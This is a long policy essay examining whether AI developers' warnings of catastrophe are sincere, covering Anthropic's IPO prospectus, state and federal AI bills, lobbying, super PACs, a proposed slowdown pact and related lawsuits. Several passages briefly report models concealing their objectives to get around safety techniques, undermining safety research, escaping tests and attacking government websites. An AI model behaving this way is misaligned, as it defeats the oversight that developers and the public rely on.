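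He is right about the extinction passage. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The phrase "concerns have been raised" is very mild compared with that estimate. The sentence also limits the concern to cases where appropriate safeguards are lacking, and Anthropic says it provides such safeguards.

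He is less obviously right about the danger in general, because Anthropic, though restrained about the end of the world, was unusually frank with investors about how it might lose control of its own products. Nolan also reports that the company told them its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine that work. It said models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result." It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

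Anthropic's prospectus has only one cautious sentence about extinction, which is some evidence against the claim that such warnings are advertising. A company is in much less legal danger if it overstates its risks in a prospectus than if it understates them. If Anthropic's executives believed that talk of extinction attracts investors, they could have included much more of it, and their lawyers would have had little reason to object. Perhaps they thought it would put buyers off, or perhaps they left the drafting to lawyers, who write everything this cautiously. A cynic can reply that one sentence was enough, because the press put it in headlines for free.

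Another of Mowshowitz's observations is more damaging to Anthropic. He reads its core business plan as "closing the loop," meaning building AI that improves itself, and says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In June Anthropic had warned the public that people might lose control of self-improving AI. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic believes that someone will build such AI anyway and that Anthropic would build it more safely. But the technology the June report warns about is a commercial goal in the prospectus, so a reader who believes the warning also learns something encouraging about the company's prospects.

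### The sales pitch

When Anthropic addresses potential investors, it leads with benefits. Its introduction, as quoted by ABC News, says AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" and will affect the economy more than electricity or the internet did. In the company's video for investors, Amodei said "we can create an age of miracles," according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said the company must manage the technology's risks carefully. At the United Nations in September, he had called AI a possible "risk to humanity as a whole."

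The change of emphasis suits the two audiences, and a person can believe in both the miracles and the danger. But if fear were the sales pitch, one would most expect to hear it in the investors' video.

Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review sees a subtler pitch. In his essay, which appears in Chinese translation as 观察者网's *Anthropic，以"救世主"为名粉饰万亿野心* (2026), he points to a passage in which Anthropic asks prospective shareholders to see their investment as a chance to take part in something larger than a transaction. He discusses this alongside a speech that co-founder Jack Clark gave to economists and bankers in Bangkok earlier in October, in which Clark said that the singularity, the point at which technology surpasses its makers, had begun. Heaven complains that Anthropic presents its technology as mysterious, dangerous and inevitable, and itself as the only company fit to handle it,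 which he suggests would appeal to any investor.

In Heaven's account, warnings of danger help sell AI, but only when combined with a promise that the developer will handle it safely. The conditional wording of the extinction sentence fits this account rather well. Clark's speech fits it less well, because a speech about the singularity mainly advertises the technology, which OpenAI and Google also have.

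Clark also made a stronger claim in the speech about how powerful AI is becoming than Anthropic did in the prospectus. He announced that the singularity was under way, while Anthropic said in the November amendment only that it might soon meet a threshold it had defined itself. Amodei has similarly made stronger claims in interviews than on paper about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

Legal liability is a weak check on the grander promises because courts usually treat vague optimism as sales talk that no sensible investor relies on. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, notes that Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus and that the words weren't legally binding. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance shareholders' interests against the public good, but experts told Ortutay that it has wide leeway in how it measures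 that good. Kreps, who had tested GPT-2 seven years earlier, said the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly."

Few filings can be compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI has put off its share sale until 2027. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, went public in June. Musk has warned of extinction for more than a decade, but SpaceX's prospectus can't have gone as far as Anthropic's filing if Mills is right that Anthropic was the first to go to such extremes. Microsoft has told shareholders in its annual reports since 2018 that problems with its AI could harm its reputation or expose it to liability. Those are risks to the company, while the statement its chief technology officer signed was about a risk to everyone.

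### The November share sale

On November 18 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81 billion, beating SpaceX's record of about $75 billion, and that the sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17 percent on their first day of trading.

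So the warnings, including one in the prospectus, did not stop investors from buying the largest share offering in history, but they may not have made investors keener either. Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Twelvefold growth in a year is enough to attract buyers without warnings of catastrophe.

A rough calculation suggests that revenue growth leaves little of the rise in Anthropic's valuation for the warnings to explain. The valuation rose from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion in November, including about $79 billion of new money from the sale. Without that money, the increase is about 47 percent. Revenue also grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since the valuations are rounded and investors were buying future profits, not last quarter's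 sales. But the company's value grew roughly in line with its business over a period that included the June report, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown.

SpaceX had raised nearly as much five months earlier, at a higher valuation, so a very large share sale evidently doesn't require a warning of extinction in the prospectus. The comparison is imperfect because SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network. The warning also didn't prevent Anthropic's share price from falling. The risk section stayed the same while the shares, Fortune reported, dropped below $83 within a week and then rose to about 45 percent above that price by December 4.

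## What developers have lobbied for and against

AI developers have used testimony, letters and draft bills to tell lawmakers what they want. Readers can use these records to test both versions of the regulation charge, which are that developers who warn of catastrophe seek regulatory capture through strict laws, or that they praise regulation in general and then oppose binding bills.

Companies write public letters knowing that reporters will read them, so the most revealing documents are two that the companies kept private: a paper OpenAI sent to European officials in 2022 and a bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026.

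### OpenAI's changing advice

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take those licenses away. Six days later, he and two co-founders wrote on OpenAI's blog that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold without licenses or audits, which they called burdensome.

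Altman's licensing proposal is the best evidence that OpenAI wanted regulatory capture, since a license protects the companies that already hold one. OpenAI would have needed a license too, and most small developers would not have. But a start-up that caught up with OpenAI would have needed government permission just as it became a threat. How much this mattered would have depended on the threshold for requiring a license, which Altman left open.

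OpenAI asked European officials for lighter regulation in 2022, according to documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission and published in June 2023. That September, while lawmakers were considering whether the EU's AI Act should treat general-purpose AI as "high-risk," a category with strict duties, OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left general-purpose models out of that category and gave their makers separate, lighter duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so the outcome can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

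The high-risk label would have burdened OpenAI, but it would probably have burdened smaller makers of general-purpose models more, so a company seeking regulatory capture might have welcomed it. OpenAI's lobbying fits the other version of the charge, in which developers try to avoid rules. Its argument wasn't unreasonable, because the Commission had designed the Act around uses of AI. Altman was less accommodating in public. In London in May 2023, eight days after he asked the Senate for licensing, he said OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

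In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for outside audits. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

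Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that August to oppose the bill. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should set the rules instead. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its engineers lived, and that Kwon hadn't criticized any of its provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it didn't cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

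Because of its cost threshold, SB 1047 would have directly burdened OpenAI and a few other large companies. It would have affected start-ups mainly if it discouraged Meta from giving away models they relied on. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who had accused the big developers of seeking regulatory capture, campaigned against the bill as a threat to open source. If they were right about what the big developers wanted, OpenAI should at least have been tempted to support the bill.

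Kwon's preference for federal law could explain why Altman asked for licensing in 2023 but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 a year later. At his next major Senate hearing, on May 8, 2025, Altman was asked about requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI, and he said it would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Kwon's preference can't explain that answer, because Altman was talking about federal rules, and approval before release is close to what he had recommended two years earlier. Two months before the hearing, OpenAI had also asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

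The most likely explanation is that the politics changed. In 2023 senators from both parties wanted to regulate AI, and by 2025 the White House opposed regulation. A sincere executive might also have decided that licensing was a mistake, but Altman didn't present his answer as a change of mind.

By September 2026, OpenAI was asking for regulation again. It called for mandatory national safety requirements and, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was lobbying Congress publicly and privately to act. Over three years, OpenAI has supported strict rules when no detailed bill was under consideration and resisted them when one was. That record is much stronger evidence for the claim that OpenAI uses talk of regulation to avoid regulation than for the claim that it seeks regulatory capture. OpenAI could weaken that reading by endorsing a specific federal bill with penalties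 and continuing to support it as it moved toward a vote.

### Anthropic in California and New York

Anthropic responded differently to SB 1047. In July 2024 it said it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. It wanted him to drop a proposed new agency and to have the state punish companies after a catastrophe, or when one was imminent, instead of enforcing detailed safety rules beforehand. Wiener made many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic wasn't certain of this.

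These changes reduced the burden on Anthropic, and also on OpenAI, Google and Meta. They did nothing to small rivals, which the bill already exempted. A company seeking capture wouldn't have asked for them, but a company that wanted fewer duties would. Still, Anthropic ended up closer to supporting a binding law than its main competitors did. (Musk supported the bill outright, although it would have covered his own AI company.)

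In 2025 House Republicans proposed barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued against this in the New York Times, calling the freeze "too blunt" because AI was changing so fast. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. OpenAI didn't formally oppose the bill, but in August it had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to federal or European ones.

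Anthropic's support for SB 53 is decent evidence that it wants some regulation, but the law required little change from the company. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's audits or liability for disasters, and Anthropic was already publishing most of what it requires. A large competitor that published less had to change more. This is a mild form of the advantage that critics worry about, though the companies at a disadvantage are giants such as Meta, not start-ups.

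New York's RAISE Act, written by State Assemblyman Alex Bores, followed a similar path. The legislature passed it in June 2025. That month, Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that its definitions were vague and that it could impose multimillion-dollar fines on smaller companies for technical violations. The complaint about smaller companies was weak, since the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53, including much lower fines. She also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the amended law.

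The ban would have restrained almost only the most advanced developers. It was also the most important part of the bill for a company that believes its models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic welcomed a law without the ban, which suggests that the company will accept quite a weak rule, but doesn't show that it worked to weaken the law.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

Congress had a stronger proposal by 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, and in July they introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main requirements, which cover transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent organizations to verify safety. For three years, the draft would also have stopped states from regulating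 how companies develop AI models, a restriction lawyers call preemption.

Preemption divided people who wanted regulation. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed on frontier safety, but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

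Anthropic appeared to side with the skeptics. The Miami Herald reported that the company urged Congress that June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, and that it said the law should require independent tests of the most powerful models.

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the process would begin with independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and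 examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) finds Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways.

- Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets standards for them. Bullock warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
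- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft didn't tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.
- Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
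- The department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

The last point is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's warnings. The company says AI is improving too fast for safety work to keep up, yet it drafted a law that could change only as fast as Congress could amend it. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI that does AI research. But the draft was still circulating in September, the same month Amodei called for a slowdown.

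Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, responded in a post quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft turned proposals Anthropic had been making for months into bill text, and that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include. The damage thresholds came from California law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He defended the courts' role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it.

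Anthropic has reason to fear such abuse, because in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Mowshowitz accepts that abuse is possible, but argues that when a mistake may be irreversible, the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards. His view fits Anthropic's own warnings better than the draft does, because a company that puts serious weight on human extinction should worry more about a court acting too late than too soon.

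*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of using safety to freeze out competitors. It quotes the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." His point applies to some regulation, but it doesn't fit this draft. Cheap audits and a high bar for blocking models would help every frontier developer, including OpenAI, and would do little to exclude small developers. The draft therefore supports the charge that developers seek light rules far more than it supports the charge of regulatory capture.

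Carney (2026) describes Anthropic's role better in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*. He thinks the AI giants don't need to take over a regulator because they write the regulations from the start. Companies routinely draft bills for legislators, and lawmakers had asked Anthropic what its ideas would look like as a bill. But the first draft often sets the terms of the negotiation, so it matters that Anthropic's was so weak.

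Anthropic also has influence over a separate bill in the Senate, which Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted some lawmakers to act. The three senators later came close to a proposal, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). The disagreements could count for or against the company, because it might have wanted either stronger or weaker tests.

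In November Amodei published principles for legislation that go well beyond the draft. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. The speed limit would affect Anthropic sooner than most competitors, since the company said in its amended prospectus that AI may soon speed up its progress dramatically. Amodei's essay doesn't bind anyone, but if Anthropic's lobbyists put that limit into a bill, it would be the strongest evidence so far that the company wants rules that would hurt it.

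### Google and Meta

Google, whose leaders outside DeepMind rarely mention extinction, has opposed strict rules more consistently. In June 2023, a month after Altman proposed a licensing agency, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to have existing regulators supervise AI in their own fields. It opposed SB 1047 the following year. In July 2025 Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act, but it complained that the Act could slow Europe down.

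Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI." Meta had also opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. The objection was reasonable and in line with Meta's business at the time. After Newsom signed the milder SB 53, Meta called it a positive step.

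Both companies have tried to avoid binding rules without first telling the public that AI could kill everyone. A developer evidently doesn't need warnings of catastrophe to lobby for light regulation, and the warnings may even make that lobbying harder. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, reporters could point out that Altman had asked for regulation, but they couldn't accuse Zuckerberg of the same inconsistency.

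The table compares the companies' positions on the main measures.

| Measure | Main binding duty | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document models; test the most powerful and report serious incidents | Lobbied against the high-risk label; later signed the code | Signed the code | Google lobbied for lighter duties, then signed the code; Meta refused to sign | Duties began in August 2025 |
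| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, shutdown ability, outside audits, liability for disasters | Opposed | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Both opposed | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws | None for developers; states could not enforce their own rules | Had asked for relief from state laws | Opposed | Lobbyists for both supported it | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
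| California SB 53 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Asked to comply through federal or European rules instead | Supported | Meta welcomed it after it passed; Google's position unclear | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | Welcomed the final version | Criticized an early version, welcomed the final one | A trade group that includes Meta opposed it; Google's position unclear | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
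| FRONTIER Act | Assessment by outside evaluators who meet federal standards | Wants a federal law; position on this bill unclear | Circulated a weaker draft of its own | Unclear | Before Congress |
| Anthropic's draft | Assessment by evaluators who certify themselves | Unclear | Wrote it | Unclear | Anthropic is revising it |

None of the four companies fully supported SB 1047, which had the strictest duties of the state bills. The laws that two or more of them welcomed mostly require developers to publish documents and report accidents. Anthropic stands out for supporting such a law before it passed and for opposing the freeze on state laws, but its lobbying differs less from that of the other companies than its leaders' statements do.

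### What they spend on lobbying

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), adds up the latest federal disclosures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. They have spent roughly $37 million since the beginning of 2024, about half of it in 2026.

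The older technology giants still spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, puts spending in the first half of the year at about $6.5 million for Google, about $5 million for Microsoft, $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI. Anthropic's spending had nearly tripled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter.

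Anthropic, whose chief executive gives the most alarming warnings, now spends considerably more on federal lobbying than OpenAI does. That alone doesn't show whether it wants strict rules or weak ones. US law requires companies to disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which bills and issues they discuss, but not which side they take. Some of the spending is also unrelated to safety. Digi.no mentions data centers, and POGO points out that government contracts can affect these companies' fortunes too.

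Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." The industry does far outspend its critics, but some of the money supports regulation. Anthropic has spent much more on election campaigns than on lobbying, and the group it funds supports regulation.

### Two campaign groups

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections. They used super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

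The larger network is Leading the Future. Its main backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. The group says it wants one national framework instead of fifty sets of rules. Brockman gave his own money, so the group's aims aren't necessarily OpenAI's policy, but we can probably learn something about the company from its president's politics.

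The other network, Public First, backs candidates from both parties who want safeguards on AI. Earle reports that Anthropic gave it $40 million in two donations, the second in late July. The total is about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, but only about a quarter of one percent of its third-quarter revenue, so it isn't much of a costly signal.

The networks' biggest fight was over Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in New York. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the two groups' spending for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the results. The groups spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. According to Earle, Anthropic-affiliated groups spent $10 million supporting him. Bores lost in June, but said afterwards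 that the spending had served "to elevate the issue of AI."

Leading the Future was more careful after that. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

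Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, including their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and in competitive races most of their money backed losing candidates (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," although it had received $40 million from an AI company.

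These campaigns suggest that frontier developers don't share a single lobbying plan. Brockman would have had no reason to fund a campaign against a safety law's author if they all wanted the same strict law to protect them from start-ups, and Anthropic wouldn't have paid to defend that author if they all wanted no law.

Anthropic's own position isn't consistent either. It was funding Public First while showing Congress a draft bill that would preempt state laws. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called preemption a generational mistake. Cimino says Anthropic would accept preemption only in return for a very strong federal standard. That view is compatible with supporting Carson, but the draft bill didn't contain such a standard.

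### Slowing down together

For a few days in September 2026, the developers seemed to agree. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development on September 12, during what *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) calls "nine startling hours."

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted the US government to waive antitrust law so that companies could coordinate their pace. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers usually end up with less choice and higher prices. An agreement to release better models more slowly could look like an agreement to limit production. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a week a consumer lawsuit quoted both men.

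*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown could be profitable even for companies that see no danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers each spend $40 billion a year on training and split the market equally. If both cut their spending to $20 billion, each saves $20 billion and keeps its half of the market. If only one makes the cut, it saves $20 billion but loses customers worth $30 billion to its competitor, which leaves it $10 billion worse off. Each company therefore has a financial reason to slow down only if the other does too.

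A company that feared catastrophe would also ask for a coordinated slowdown, and for the same reason, so support for one is weak evidence of motive. Outsiders could learn more from the terms. A private agreement about release dates would be easy to explain as a cartel, but that explanation would be hard to apply to an agreement that delayed only dangerous kinds of training, let outsiders check compliance, and put the savings into safety research.

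The effect on smaller companies also depends on the terms. A pact among the four leaders would let other companies catch up, which is the opposite of what a company seeking regulatory capture would want. But if the government imposed the same pace on all developers, those already ahead might stay ahead. More basically, Karpf questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all.

On September 29, AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

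The accord imposes no costs on smaller rivals, so it doesn't support the charge of regulatory capture. It fits the charge of avoiding regulation better, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces embarrassment but no fine. But the warnings can't be what the six companies have in common, because Nvidia and Meta, whose chief executives play down the danger, agreed to the same terms as Anthropic. A light set of promises appeals to companies that fear AI as well as those that fear only regulation.

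The agreement on auditors is the part most likely to matter, but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's draft bill because the companies will hire their own auditors. An auditor who finds a serious problem may lose a customer. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, auditors would at least have to meet federal standards.

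## What the warnings have cost developers

Auditors whom the developers hire themselves are unlikely to do them much harm, but developers also had more serious trouble in 2026. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for almost three weeks, and two groups of plaintiffs cited executives' own words in court. A company that warned of catastrophe only to sell AI would want to avoid such trouble, so the trouble could be evidence that the warnings were sincere. But it is good evidence only if the warnings helped cause the trouble and the speakers foresaw it.

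### The models that went offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what American companies may sell abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the directive was meant to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took them offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check every user's nationality. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns. The models returned the next day.

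It is unclear what those concerns were. Zafar (2026) writes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained the controls, even to Anthropic.

Officials may have been reacting to what the models could do. Britain's AI Security Institute had already shown that an earlier Mythos model could break into a simulated corporate network, so the US government had grounds for concern regardless of what Anthropic said. Lawfare reported in October that OpenAI had also initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since February, and ill will could explain why it received an order rather than a request.

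If a warning did contribute, it was probably Anthropic's warning about hacking. A ban on foreign users makes sense if a hostile government might use Mythos to attack American computers, but it does little to address the fear that AI will escape human control, since such a model would be no safer if only Americans used it. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the effects of warning of extinction.

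Having the two models offline for 19 days was probably expensive for Anthropic. Its revenue that quarter averaged about $127 million a day. If 25% of that depended on the two models (an invented share) and customers didn't switch to older ones, the company would have lost about $600 million in revenue. The order also came eleven days after Anthropic announced its draft prospectus, when a company planning to sell shares would particularly want its best products on the market.

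### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had a different cause. Nolan reports that the company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk," a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

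In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that, whoever wins, the dispute could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

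All this is weak evidence about warnings of catastrophe, because Anthropic got the label for refusing a customer's terms. An executive could refuse to help with mass surveillance, or agree to supply the military, whatever they believed about extinction. The refusal does show that Anthropic will sometimes give up business for a principle, which makes it slightly more likely that Amodei means what he says about extinction.

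### Sued for agreeing to slow down

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains their antitrust claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. The plaintiffs say the agreement began with the statement that employees of several developers signed in July, but was mostly made on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay.

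The subscribers object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, has himself warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety.

To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies reached an agreement, since competitors who independently do the same thing don't break antitrust law. Public praise for a rival's essay may not be enough to prove one. If the plaintiffs do win, US law entitles them to three times their losses. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

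The executives' statements clearly helped to cause this lawsuit. Meta also builds advanced models, but Zuckerberg declined to join the calls for a slowdown, and the subscribers didn't sue Meta. They sued over the proposed slowdown, however, not the warning. A warning that AI might kill everyone would not, by itself, have given them a basis for an antitrust case.

Amodei also knew about this risk. His essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," and he published it without having one. He may not get one, since Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Someone who wanted only publicity could have left the proposal out and still made headlines. Amodei's willingness to take the risk therefore shows that he wanted coordination, but his reasons are less clear, because a joint slowdown can also save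 competitors money.

### Sued over the danger itself

The second lawsuit relies more directly on the warnings. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on the complaint itself, the complaint quotes Altman's 2015 joke about AI ending the world and cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly."

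The nonprofits are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. They say it is unlawful to build AI that improves itself or that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of thinking, and to deploy any system that could cause a catastrophe, break into other people's computers or escape its developer's control.

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers public health or interferes with people's use of their property.

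Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case is plausible. Persuading a judge to freeze five companies' most advanced work will probably be much harder. The companies had filed no response by November 13, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

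The warnings help the nonprofits argue that the companies knew about the danger. A manufacturer can often claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but Amodei would have trouble making that claim. Altman's joke is less useful against OpenAI because he made it before the company existed.

Still, the nonprofits would probably have sued even if developers had given no warnings. They also sued Meta, whose chief executive has dismissed fears of an AI takeover for a decade. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) says the complaint also describes models escaping from tests and attacking government websites. The headline of the plaintiffs' announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

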